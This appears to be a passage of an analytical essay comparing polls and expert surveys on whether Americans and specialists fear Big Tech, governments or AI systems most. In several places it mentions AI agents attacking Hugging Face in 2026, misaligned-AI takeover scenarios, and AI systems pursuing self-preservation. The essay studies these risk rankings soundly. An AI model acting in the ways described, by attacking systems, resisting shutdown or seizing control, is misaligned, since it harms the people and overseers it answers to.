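Any new control over AI developers or the governments that oversee them will need some public support. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, 52% of American voters chose Big Tech and 47% chose big government when asked which was the greater threat to the country's future. In 2019, the figures were 35% and 58% respectively.

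### Big Tech against big government

Two firms, one Democratic and one Republican, interviewed 1,002 registered voters for Fox between 12 and 15 June. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points. The margin on the gap between two answers is about twice as large, because a voter who switches from one to the other changes both. For shares *p* and *q* among *n* voters, that margin is 1.96 × √[(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*], or 6.2 points here. Big Tech's 5-point lead is within this margin, so the two could be tied.

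The change since 2019 is much too large to be sampling error. Big government led by 23 points then, and the gap has since moved by 28 points. If the earlier poll also had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that change is about 8.5 points. A little of the movement may come from a fall in the share of voters who chose neither, from 7% in 2019 to 1% in 2026.

The term "Big Tech" in the question also brings to mind social media, online shopping and phones, which angered many people before they had heard of ChatGPT. In Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power in Politics* (2026), 69% said social media companies have too much political power, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats. But people may not distinguish the older companies from AI developers. According to HeadTopics' *Desconfianza Masiva en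 Tech*, a CNN poll in May found that 69% did not trust companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon to act in their customers' interests, and the same share distrusted AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Whether people rank government or technology as the bigger threat depends a good deal on the answers they can choose from. Big Tech led Fox's poll of voters with 52%, but Gallup's *Perceived Threat From Big Business Growing* reports that in a December 2025 poll, 45% named big government, 32% big technology, 20% big business and 3% big labour (trade unions). If Gallup had not offered business as an answer and everyone who chose it had picked technology instead, technology would have led there too, also with 52%, though some would surely have picked government.

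The list cannot explain why the two polls differ on Republicans. In Gallup's poll, 60% of Republicans named big government, which leaves at most 40% for everything else, whereas Fox found them evenly split. Republicans may have turned against technology companies in the six months between the polls, or registered voters may differ from adults in general.

### A burglar and the police

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Companies therefore did better than the government, unlike in Fox's survey, where Big Tech did slightly worse.

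These results are consistent because Fox asked who threatens the country, while Pew asked whether the government is good at a particular job. Someone can fear AI companies and also doubt that the government can control them, and the doubt makes the fear worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, who blamed both the companies and the government when she complained that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want". Pew's question about companies is harder to classify, since a company can be irresponsible through greed as well as incompetence.

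YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults for CBS News in May. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to make sure people use AI appropriately. Large majorities also thought AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science or make everyday tasks easier.

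Despite doubts about the government, most Americans want it to do more to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. Few people so far therefore share Thiel's fear of regulators, although the question was about what the US government has done, not about a world authority. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 76% said businesses were not open enough about how they use it.

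Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that Americans' average confidence in their national institutions has been below 30% for five years in a row. People who doubt the government on most subjects were unlikely to trust it on AI. Companies seem to face similar distrust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey conducted with Bentley University, found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

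### Whom people want in charge

In December 2025 Fox asked 1,001 voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). About one in ten wanted no regulation.

The industry came first only because Fox split the government into three options. The states, Congress and the president together got 61%, more than twice the industry's share, and the industry's lead over Congress is within the margin of error. The president's low share is more informative, because it suggests that few people would welcome a centralised project run from the White House. Some respondents, though, may have been thinking of Donald Trump rather than of presidents in general.

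In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, without offering companies as an option. Respondents preferred the federal government by 52% to 15%, and a third were unsure. Republicans, who often defend the powers of the states, also preferred the federal government, by 47% to 15%.

In the Bentley-Gallup survey, only 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, a smaller share than among all adults. Yet Balara reports that younger voters, like women, tended to think the industry should monitor its own creations, while men and voters over 65 preferred Congress. Young people may distrust companies but think nobody else understands the technology well enough to supervise it. However, the two polls asked different questions about six months apart, so these views may conflict less than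 they seem to.

People agree much more when a poll offers them independent oversight. Quinnipiac's September poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. An independent board was also the most common choice in the ITIF poll during the Pentagon dispute. But the word "independent" is appealing, and neither poll asked who should appoint or pay the experts.

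Doubts about the government's ability to manage AI are older than ChatGPT. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop or manage AI in the public's interest (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). University researchers and the US military ranked highest, with about half of respondents having at least a fair amount of confidence in them. Most technology companies ranked above the federal and state governments, but Facebook came last. Pew's 2026 gap between companies and the government was smaller but in the same direction.

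### Sixty years of big government

Gallup has asked Americans since 1965 whether big government, big business or big labour is the biggest threat to the country's future. Big labour came second in the first poll, with 29%, according to Reason's *New Poll Finds Concerns About Big Government Near All-Time High*. By December 2025, only 5% named it.

| Poll | Big government | Big business |
|---|---|---|
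| 1965 | 35% | 17% |
| October 2000 | 65% | 22% |
| July 2002 | 47% | 38% |
| December 2013 | 72% | 21% |
| 2016 | 67% | 26% |
| December 2025 | 57% | 37% |

Big government has come first every time. Gallup's *Record High in U.S. Say Big Government Greatest Threat* covers the 2013 poll, when the share of Americans naming it peaked. Government Executive's *Americans See Big Government as a Threat in Record Numbers* (2013) reports that most Democrats named it that year, the first time a majority of them had done so under a Democratic president.

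Fear of big business jumped 16 points in 2002, which Gallup's *More Americans Now View Big Business as Threat* attributes to corporate scandals, the best known of which was the collapse of the energy company Enron. Most of the increase had disappeared by 2013. A similar reaction against technology companies could also fade, especially if it comes from a few years of bad news rather than a settled view about who should control AI.

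The latest increase has a less obvious cause. Axios (2026) notes that people usually fear business more during recessions, but the United States was not in one at the end of 2025. Democrats also tend to fear business more under a Republican president, but that cannot explain why the figure for independents also rose, from 26% in 2016 to 40%.

It is unclear whether the AI accidents of 2026 have had the effect that Enron had. Fox's poll came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could not capture any reaction to the attack. Answers to broader questions have changed little. Quinnipiac found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September that 53% did. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64% said much the same in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October.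 These questions were about AI in general, so someone who already thought it harmful or too fast could have become much angrier with OpenAI without changing either answer.

### When the presidency changes hands

Party loyalty strongly affects these answers. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with February 2026, a year into Trump's second term.

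| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Republicans used to be more doubtful about the government than Democrats by 16 points, but Democrats are now more doubtful by 13. The overall figure for companies stayed the same because a rise in confidence among Republicans offset a fall among Democrats. The two parties had held almost the same opinion of companies before the change of president. Many technology executives attended Trump's inauguration, which may have led both parties to see the industry as his ally.

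The reversal had already happened by March 2025, two months after Trump took office. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites a Pew survey from that month in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. The new administration had had little time to regulate anything, so most of the change was probably a reaction to who was in power, though people could also have been judging Trump's stated plans.

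Such answers may therefore not reflect a view about governments in general. A Democrat who says in 2026 that the government cannot be trusted with AI may mean that Trump cannot be trusted with it, and might want a strong federal regulator under another president. Public support for a centralised project could also depend on who was president at the time of the poll.

Answers to the question about threats depend less on who is president. In December 2025, with their own party in the White House, 77% of Republicans told Gallup that big government was a bigger threat than business or labour, down from 88% under Barack Obama (The Washington Times, 2015). For many Republicans, "big government" probably means taxes, agencies and regulations rather than the president. Democrats' answers changed more. In 2016, 51% of them named big government, and by 2025, 56% named big business.

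### The cultural theory of risk

Party loyalty explains why people change their minds when the president changes, but not why someone would fear government or business in the first place. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, so people focus on those that help them defend their preferred way of life. In their view, people take a danger more seriously if it discredits institutions they already dislike, and find reasons to dismiss it if addressing it would require changes they oppose.

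Researchers who developed the theory usually describe four outlooks, which differ in how far people think rules and rank should govern their lives and how strongly they feel bound to a group. The last column of the table applies the theory to AI.

| Outlook | What its holders value | What they would probably fear about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Markets and personal freedom | Governments using AI as a reason for control |
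| Egalitarian | Equality and shared decisions | Companies and billionaires gaining power |
| Hierarchist | Order, rank and expertise | Criminals, rival states and systems that disobey |
| Fatalist | Getting by in a world they cannot change | Harm that nobody can prevent |

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to replace him, sounded like a fatalist when he told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

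One of the best experiments supporting the theory, reported in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (Kahan et al., 2009), also concerned a new technology. Most of the Americans in the study knew little about nanotechnology. Among those given no further information, outlook made little difference to how they judged the risks. Among those who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits, people who favoured markets and hierarchy became more positive, while people who favoured equality and community became more negative. If people respond to information about AI in the same way, explaining it better to the public could increase disagreement.

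The main objection is that outlooks explain little. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reviewed surveys that measured them and concluded that they typically accounted for only about 5% to 10% of the differences in how people judged risks. Knowing that someone is an egalitarian would then only slightly improve a guess about her fears. Defenders can answer that short questionnaires measure outlooks badly and so understate their effect. That may be true, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

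Polls about AI give the theory mixed support. It would predict Republicans' lasting fear of big government, since the party has many individualists. But outlooks should change slowly, so they cannot explain why Democrats' doubts about AI regulation rose by 20 points in about two years. Nor do they explain why most groups of voters in Fox's poll moved towards fearing Big Tech, or why both parties object equally to the political power of social media companies. Party is also only a rough substitute for outlook. A better test would measure people's outlooks and then ask them to rank companies, governments and AI systems.

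### Outside the United States

People in many other countries have more faith in their own governments. In early 2025 Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 25 countries besides the United States, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 32% did not, counting each country equally regardless of population. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%. It was about two-thirds or more in Germany, Indonesia, Israel and several other countries.

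Americans look unusually distrustful in another international comparison. dev.ua, citing Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, against an average of 54%. In Pew's survey of March 2025, 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans had at least some trust, so its national figure must have been higher than 31%. The level depends on the wording and the sample, but both surveys suggest that the American debate starts from much deeper distrust of government than debates in most other countries.

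People were less willing to trust foreign powers. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This resembles Amodei's ranking of China as a greater danger than the democracies. But Pew asked about effective regulation, and someone could fear China because they expect it to regulate its companies very effectively.

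The low figure for the United States is a problem for anyone who wants one American AGI project to act for the world. In the median country, 48% of respondents did not trust the United States even to regulate AI, a much smaller power than sole control of the strongest systems. Most of the interviews, held between January and April 2025, took place at the start of Trump's second term, so some of the distrust may again have been distrust of him. The figures cover only governments and the EU, so they cannot show whether people in India or Germany would rank AI developers as more dangerous.

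Americans have higher priorities for AI than competing with China. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. Just under half said so about competing with China. In a Fox poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

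### People, machines and other catastrophes

When Quinnipiac asked Americans in a September poll which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The poll came two months after the attack on Hugging Face showed what autonomous agents could do.

The result shows that a substantial minority shares MIRI's ranking, which puts AI systems above every human institution. It does not show whether the public fears governments or companies more than AI systems, because "humans" includes dictators, chief executives, terrorists and teenagers making fake videos. The same poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

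Many people also take the danger of extinction seriously when asked about it. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Washington Post and ABC News poll with a stricter question, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, according to Báo Mới's *Big Tech*. The fear seems less prominent when people describe AI in their own terms. When Fox recorded voters' feelings about AI in June, 5% mentioned threats to jobs, 3% the potential for abuse and 1% fears out of science fiction.

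Direct comparisons with other catastrophes are rarer and older. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about various things ending the human race. About two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons and about world war, roughly half about pandemics and about climate change, and slightly fewer than half about AI. Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that AI has since overtaken the others, because Quinnipiac asked about a threat to survival rather than the end of the race. It also did not ask about war or disease, and concern about those could have risen as well.

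Such a list also presents dangers as separate when they could be part of the same event. A respondent who says she worries more about nuclear war than about AI may be worrying about a war that AI would help to start.

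## How experts and AI safety specialists rank the dangers

Experts' lists of AI dangers also separate things that could be part of the same event. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues list competition between developers and the centralisation of power as separate risks, although one could easily lead to the other. They admit that their categories overlap, but comparing dangers requires some kind of list, and few earlier surveys had tried to compare so many.

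### Twenty-four risks over five years

The study's 272 experts came from 37 countries. About two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them.

For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios for the next five years. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

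The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were almost tied. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49 out of 5, power centralisation scored 3.47 and false information scored 3.44. These averages are a poor measure of extreme outcomes because the steps on the scale are very uneven. Level 3 covers up to 99 deaths, level 4 up to a million and level 5 more than a million, but each step adds only one point. The risks differ more in their chance of causing a level 5 catastrophe.

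| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed about as high as power centralisation.

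The gap between power centralisation and competition under business as usual is too small to mean much. The 95% interval is 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 12.0% to 21.6% for competition. These intervals account for the possibility that different experts would have answered differently, but not for the possibility that experts in general are wrong.

Between the two scenarios, mitigations reduced the figure for competition by about 10 points but the figure for power by only 7. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think some risks are easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that higher figures have further to fall. The last explanation doesn't explain this difference, because the figure for competition started lower and fell further.

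Some of the experts' comments suggest they did think races were easier to deal with. One proposed that developers jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it, but was less sure what would work between countries. Another wrote about power, saying that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage grows and technical fixes have little effect.

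### What the categories contain

None of the 24 risks refers only to governments, companies or AI systems. "Dangerous capabilities", the risk rated as having the highest chance of catastrophe, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and plain failures. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI, whether by a national army or one person with a chatbot. A high rating for either risk therefore doesn't clearly support people who fear AI systems most or those who fear governments most.

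Power centralisation is also broader than human takeover. Its full name includes "unfair distribution of benefits", and it covers any group that gains power or wealth by controlling AI. One expert who rated it pointed out that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of them now AI companies, made up 38% of the index. Another worried that established companies would force valuable startups to close.

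The threshold for catastrophe makes these milder readings more likely, because a loss of more than $100 billion counts even if nobody dies. One expert complained that a million software engineers who had each earned $100,000 would reach that figure if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was doing well. The 18% for power centralisation is therefore the estimated chance of something very costly or very bad happening, and the chance of a dictatorship can be only part of it.

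Combining the figures for different risks would also be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts expect a catastrophe, because they did not ask the experts about the risks together and several could happen at once. For example, a cyberattack using a stolen model might count under four or five headings.

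Even the separate figures could be much too high. The experts know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often rate extreme events as more likely than skilled forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to complete a long survey about its risks. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but the true chance could then still be a tenth of the estimate. Forecasting tournaments produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million.

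Another weakness of the ranking is that different people rated each risk, based on the expertise they claimed. The panel included 80 people who claimed expertise in power centralisation and 68 who claimed it in competitive dynamics. Each group may be especially worried about its own subject, and some groups more than others.

A separate question avoids this problem. All the experts saw the whole list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Competitive dynamics was not in the top five. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so experts chose power centralisation nearly twice as often as chance would predict. This is better evidence than the severity scores that these experts worry more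 about concentrated power than about competitive dynamics, though most of them chose neither.

### Who is responsible

The experts gave general-purpose AI developers a typical responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, and rated governance actors about the same. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Among industries, they thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed.

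An actor can have a duty to prevent a harm without being likely to cause it, so these ratings don't show that the experts think developers and governments want to cause harm. The term "governance actor" covers bodies that create or enforce laws and standards for AI. A police force that used AI to track dissidents would fit better under "deployer", the term for an organisation that puts AI to use. By rating governance actors highly, the experts were therefore saying that regulators should protect people, not that the state is likely to attack them. One expert gave governance actors more responsibility than companies because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public".

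The rating for developers is harder to interpret, because experts gave a single number for obligation, capability and causal influence together. An expert could give a developer 5 because its managers are reckless or because its engineers are the only people who can fix the problem. Some comments came close to blaming developers. One expert thought that companies that lobby against regulation should bear far more responsibility than they otherwise would. Others defended the developers, and one compared AI to a knife, whose manufacturer is less responsible for a stabbing than the person holding it.

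Saeri and colleagues take these results as a warning that the actors with the most responsibility may do too little, because they are not the ones who would suffer most. Competition gives developers a reason to cut precautions and to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governments could then fail together, although experts rely on each to make up for the other's failures.

The study doesn't show where to spend money or effort, because its experts did not say which precautions would work or what they would cost.

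### What worries AI researchers

Most AI researchers, unlike the Delphi experts, don't specialise in AI risk, and their worries are more ordinary. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI and related subjects online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 replies. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

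The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. No worry was clearly the most common.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse through incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
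| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Technology companies | 2.1% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% put existential risk first, and see this as a corrective to the attention it gets in the media and in policy. But the figure depends on how they sorted answers into categories. They could have counted an answer about losing control of AI under alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%) or disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories come to 10.4%, or slightly less if some answers were in more than one. Power concentration, technology companies and profit-driven development (3.2%) together come to at most 9.2%. Both totals are close to the share for malicious use, so a different concern could have ranked first if the categories had been drawn differently.

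The malicious use category covers several kinds of actor. Its definition mentions criminals and members of the public, but the answer chosen to illustrate it blames "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". There are categories for poor regulation and for technology companies but none for governments that abuse AI, so researchers who fear the state may be scattered among malicious use, privacy and manipulation.

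O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers about misuse and jobs fit this view. The answers about AGI fit it less well, since 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey did not define AGI. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed).

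The survey is also old for this subject. It ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers might now answer differently about losing control of AI, but they might equally be more worried about the companies that let it happen.

### How the wording changes the answer

A better-known survey seems to contradict the 3% figure. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

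O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as if they could predict the future and leaves no room for other ways of describing their concerns. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their criticism is fair when it comes to ranking, because a question about extinction alone can't show whether people worry more about something else. However, their own question doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, since someone can believe they have a 10% chance of dying in a car crash and still name rent as their biggest worry.

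In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may have thought the danger exaggerated but still serious enough for someone to work on. A newspaper could cite the first figure to report that experts were alarmed, or the second to report that they were sceptical.

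Field also found a large gap between professions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers were even more doubtful that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, averaging 1.29 against 2.93 for academics.

The least concerned experts also knew least about AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field may be right to suggest that explaining such concepts would help, but people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, so the survey cannot show that learning the concepts made anyone more afraid. The survey also included only a handful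 of safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field worked, and only about 10% of the people invited took part.

### Where specialists would add effort

People who work on existential risk have recently begun to ask whether they pay too much attention to AI systems and too little to the people who might control them. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed its attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published.

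The survey asked whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on AI-enabled human takeover received the most support, averaging +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. That negative score came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment.

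These people still feared AI. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual estimates ran from 5% to 95%. Someone can consider misalignment the greatest danger and still think an additional researcher would do more good on another problem, because so many people already work on misalignment. One respondent said their answers reflected which problems were most neglected. Another thought national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, but that the danger of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies. A third expected politicians and the public to find human takeover easier to understand.

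Only 15% of attendees included technical AI safety research when choosing up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth out of 14 options, while advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest. This ranking may partly explain the low score for misalignment, if respondents associated misalignment with technical research. It doesn't necessarily mean that they wanted fewer restraints on AI systems, since good policy can also prevent an AI takeover.

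MacAskill, who argues that AI safety is mainly about who guides the future, ran his own survey at the summit. He asked attendees to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. The 16 people who replied put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. The effect of AI on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth.

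MacAskill combined the answers with Borda scores, which give an area more points the higher each person ranks it. An area can therefore win even when most people rank another area first. In an invented example, nine of 16 people rank misalignment first and power concentration second, while the other seven rank power concentration first and misalignment fifth. With eight points for first place, seven for second and four for fifth, power concentration wins by 119 points to 100. For this reason, a Borda ranking should be reported with the individual votes. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

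### The summit and its reading list

A critic of the larger summit survey objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared one set of ideas. Prominent members of that community had written widely read memos arguing for more work on human takeover, and the organisers had put some of these on the reading list. The organisers then surveyed the attendees and presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. The critic estimated that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

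One of the organisers accepted that the attendees were a selected group but thought the memos had less effect than the critic implied. The organisers recommended some memos at first but soon ordered them by attendees' votes, and memos about the dangers of aligned AI did well. Disagreements about how the field spent its resources also predated the survey and were part of the reason for it. The organiser thought many people had probably answered before they read the memos, but did not have full data.

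Comparing early answers with late ones would help to settle this. If people who answered before the memos circulated gave human takeover just as much priority, the reading list could not have caused the result. The choice of whom to invite could still have skewed it. One commenter named several groups with different views, including MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and an attendee estimated that only about half of those groups were decently represented. MIRI's supporters would probably have been much less willing to move effort away from misalignment.

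The critic also found the question ambiguous. Some people may have assumed the total budget was fixed, so more for one danger would mean less for another. Others may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of almost everything. A score of −0.14 could therefore mean that misalignment receives too much attention, or only that attention to other dangers should grow faster.

Specialists already disagreed in 2021 about how an AI catastrophe would happen. In a survey that year, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers invited assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other scenarios" category. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios". The median total for the three scenarios in which misaligned AI gains control, two of them based on Christiano's *What failure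 looks like*, was 50%.

Individual respondents did not think the scenarios were equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The 50% and the summit's −0.14 measure different things, because the 2021 researchers said what would have gone wrong, while those at the summit said where to add effort. Both groups could hold the same beliefs, so the two figures don't show that specialists have lost interest in misalignment.

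### A European panel

Concentrated power also came first in a European survey, but there the concern was power held by companies. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a "policy Delphi", a version of the Delphi method used to identify disagreements and policy options rather than reach agreement. In April and May 2024, 22 people answered the first round, including five from EU institutions and only two from industry. Each could choose up to three AI risks as the most prominent for democratic societies.

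Twelve panelists, or 55%, chose "concentration of power to AI companies". Ten chose disinformation and electoral targeting, nine chose unfairness and discrimination, and five chose the safety of advanced AI. Companies led disinformation by only two people. The panel did not reconsider the question later, as experts usually do in a Delphi study, because the second round moved on to policies.

The question also favoured this answer. It was about democratic societies, which makes people think of political power more than of pandemics. It had no matching option for government power, so someone who feared a president and a chief executive equally could have named only the chief executive directly. The closest option to government power was privacy and surveillance, which five people chose.

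Part of the panel's fear of companies was about American ones. In another question, 55% named the power of the largest US-based AI companies, and the threat that industry would capture its regulators, as one of the most important gaps in EU policy. But in the second round, the panel gave the idea of creating European giants to compete with them an average of only 2.79 out of 5, while stricter competition rules scored 4.32. One respondent used the same reasoning as people who fear competition most, doubting that a European company would serve citizens any better because it would face the same competitive pressure as the American ones.

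### Why the winners differ

| Who answered | When | Task | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 AI safety and governance researchers | 2021 | Divide the probability of an AI catastrophe among scenarios | "Other scenarios", with a median of 20% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Estimate the chance of extinction or similar | Nothing, as this question ranked no dangers |
| 22 European policy experts | Spring 2024 | Choose up to three risks to democratic societies | Power of AI companies (55%) |
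| 3,718 AI researchers | Summer 2024 | Name one main worry in their own words | Malicious use (10.6%) |
| Experts in each of 24 risks | Late 2025 | Estimate harm over five years | Dangerous capabilities (21.5% chance of catastrophe) |
| The whole panel of 272 experts | Late 2025 | Choose up to three main concerns for the next five years | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 59 summit attendees | Early 2026 | Say where to add or reduce effort | Human takeover (+0.78) |
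| 16 summit attendees | Early 2026 | Rank nine areas for a capable person to work on | Concentration of human power |

Part of the difference comes from the period people had in mind. The typical summit attendee thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033, after the Delphi study's five-year period ends. Someone who thinks a dictator would need AGI to seize power could therefore rank human takeover first at the summit and give it a low chance in the Delphi study. Cyberattacks are already possible, so they tend to rank higher when the period is short.

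Rankings also depend on the options a survey offers. Power concentration came first or second whenever specialists chose from a list that included it, but only 3.9% of AI researchers mentioned it when asked an open question. Seeing it on a list may have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked, or specialists may fear it more than other researchers do. A survey could separate these explanations by giving half of each group the list and asking the other half an open question.

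No survey in the table offered governments and companies as competing answers, so none shows which of them experts fear more. Experts who agree that concentrated power is a leading danger could be thinking of a president, a general or the head of an AI developer. It would be easy to ask the same respondents to estimate the chance that each actor causes a defined harm within a fixed period, and then to say separately who should prevent that harm and where they would assign one more researcher. Their answers might well produce three different rankings.

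## How the rankings steer money, careers and laws

Funders and career advisers have to decide where the next researcher should work before better surveys are available. Some publish rankings of the dangers to explain their decisions. But people can also choose a job or back a law first and then look for a danger that justifies the choice.

### Reasons and excuses

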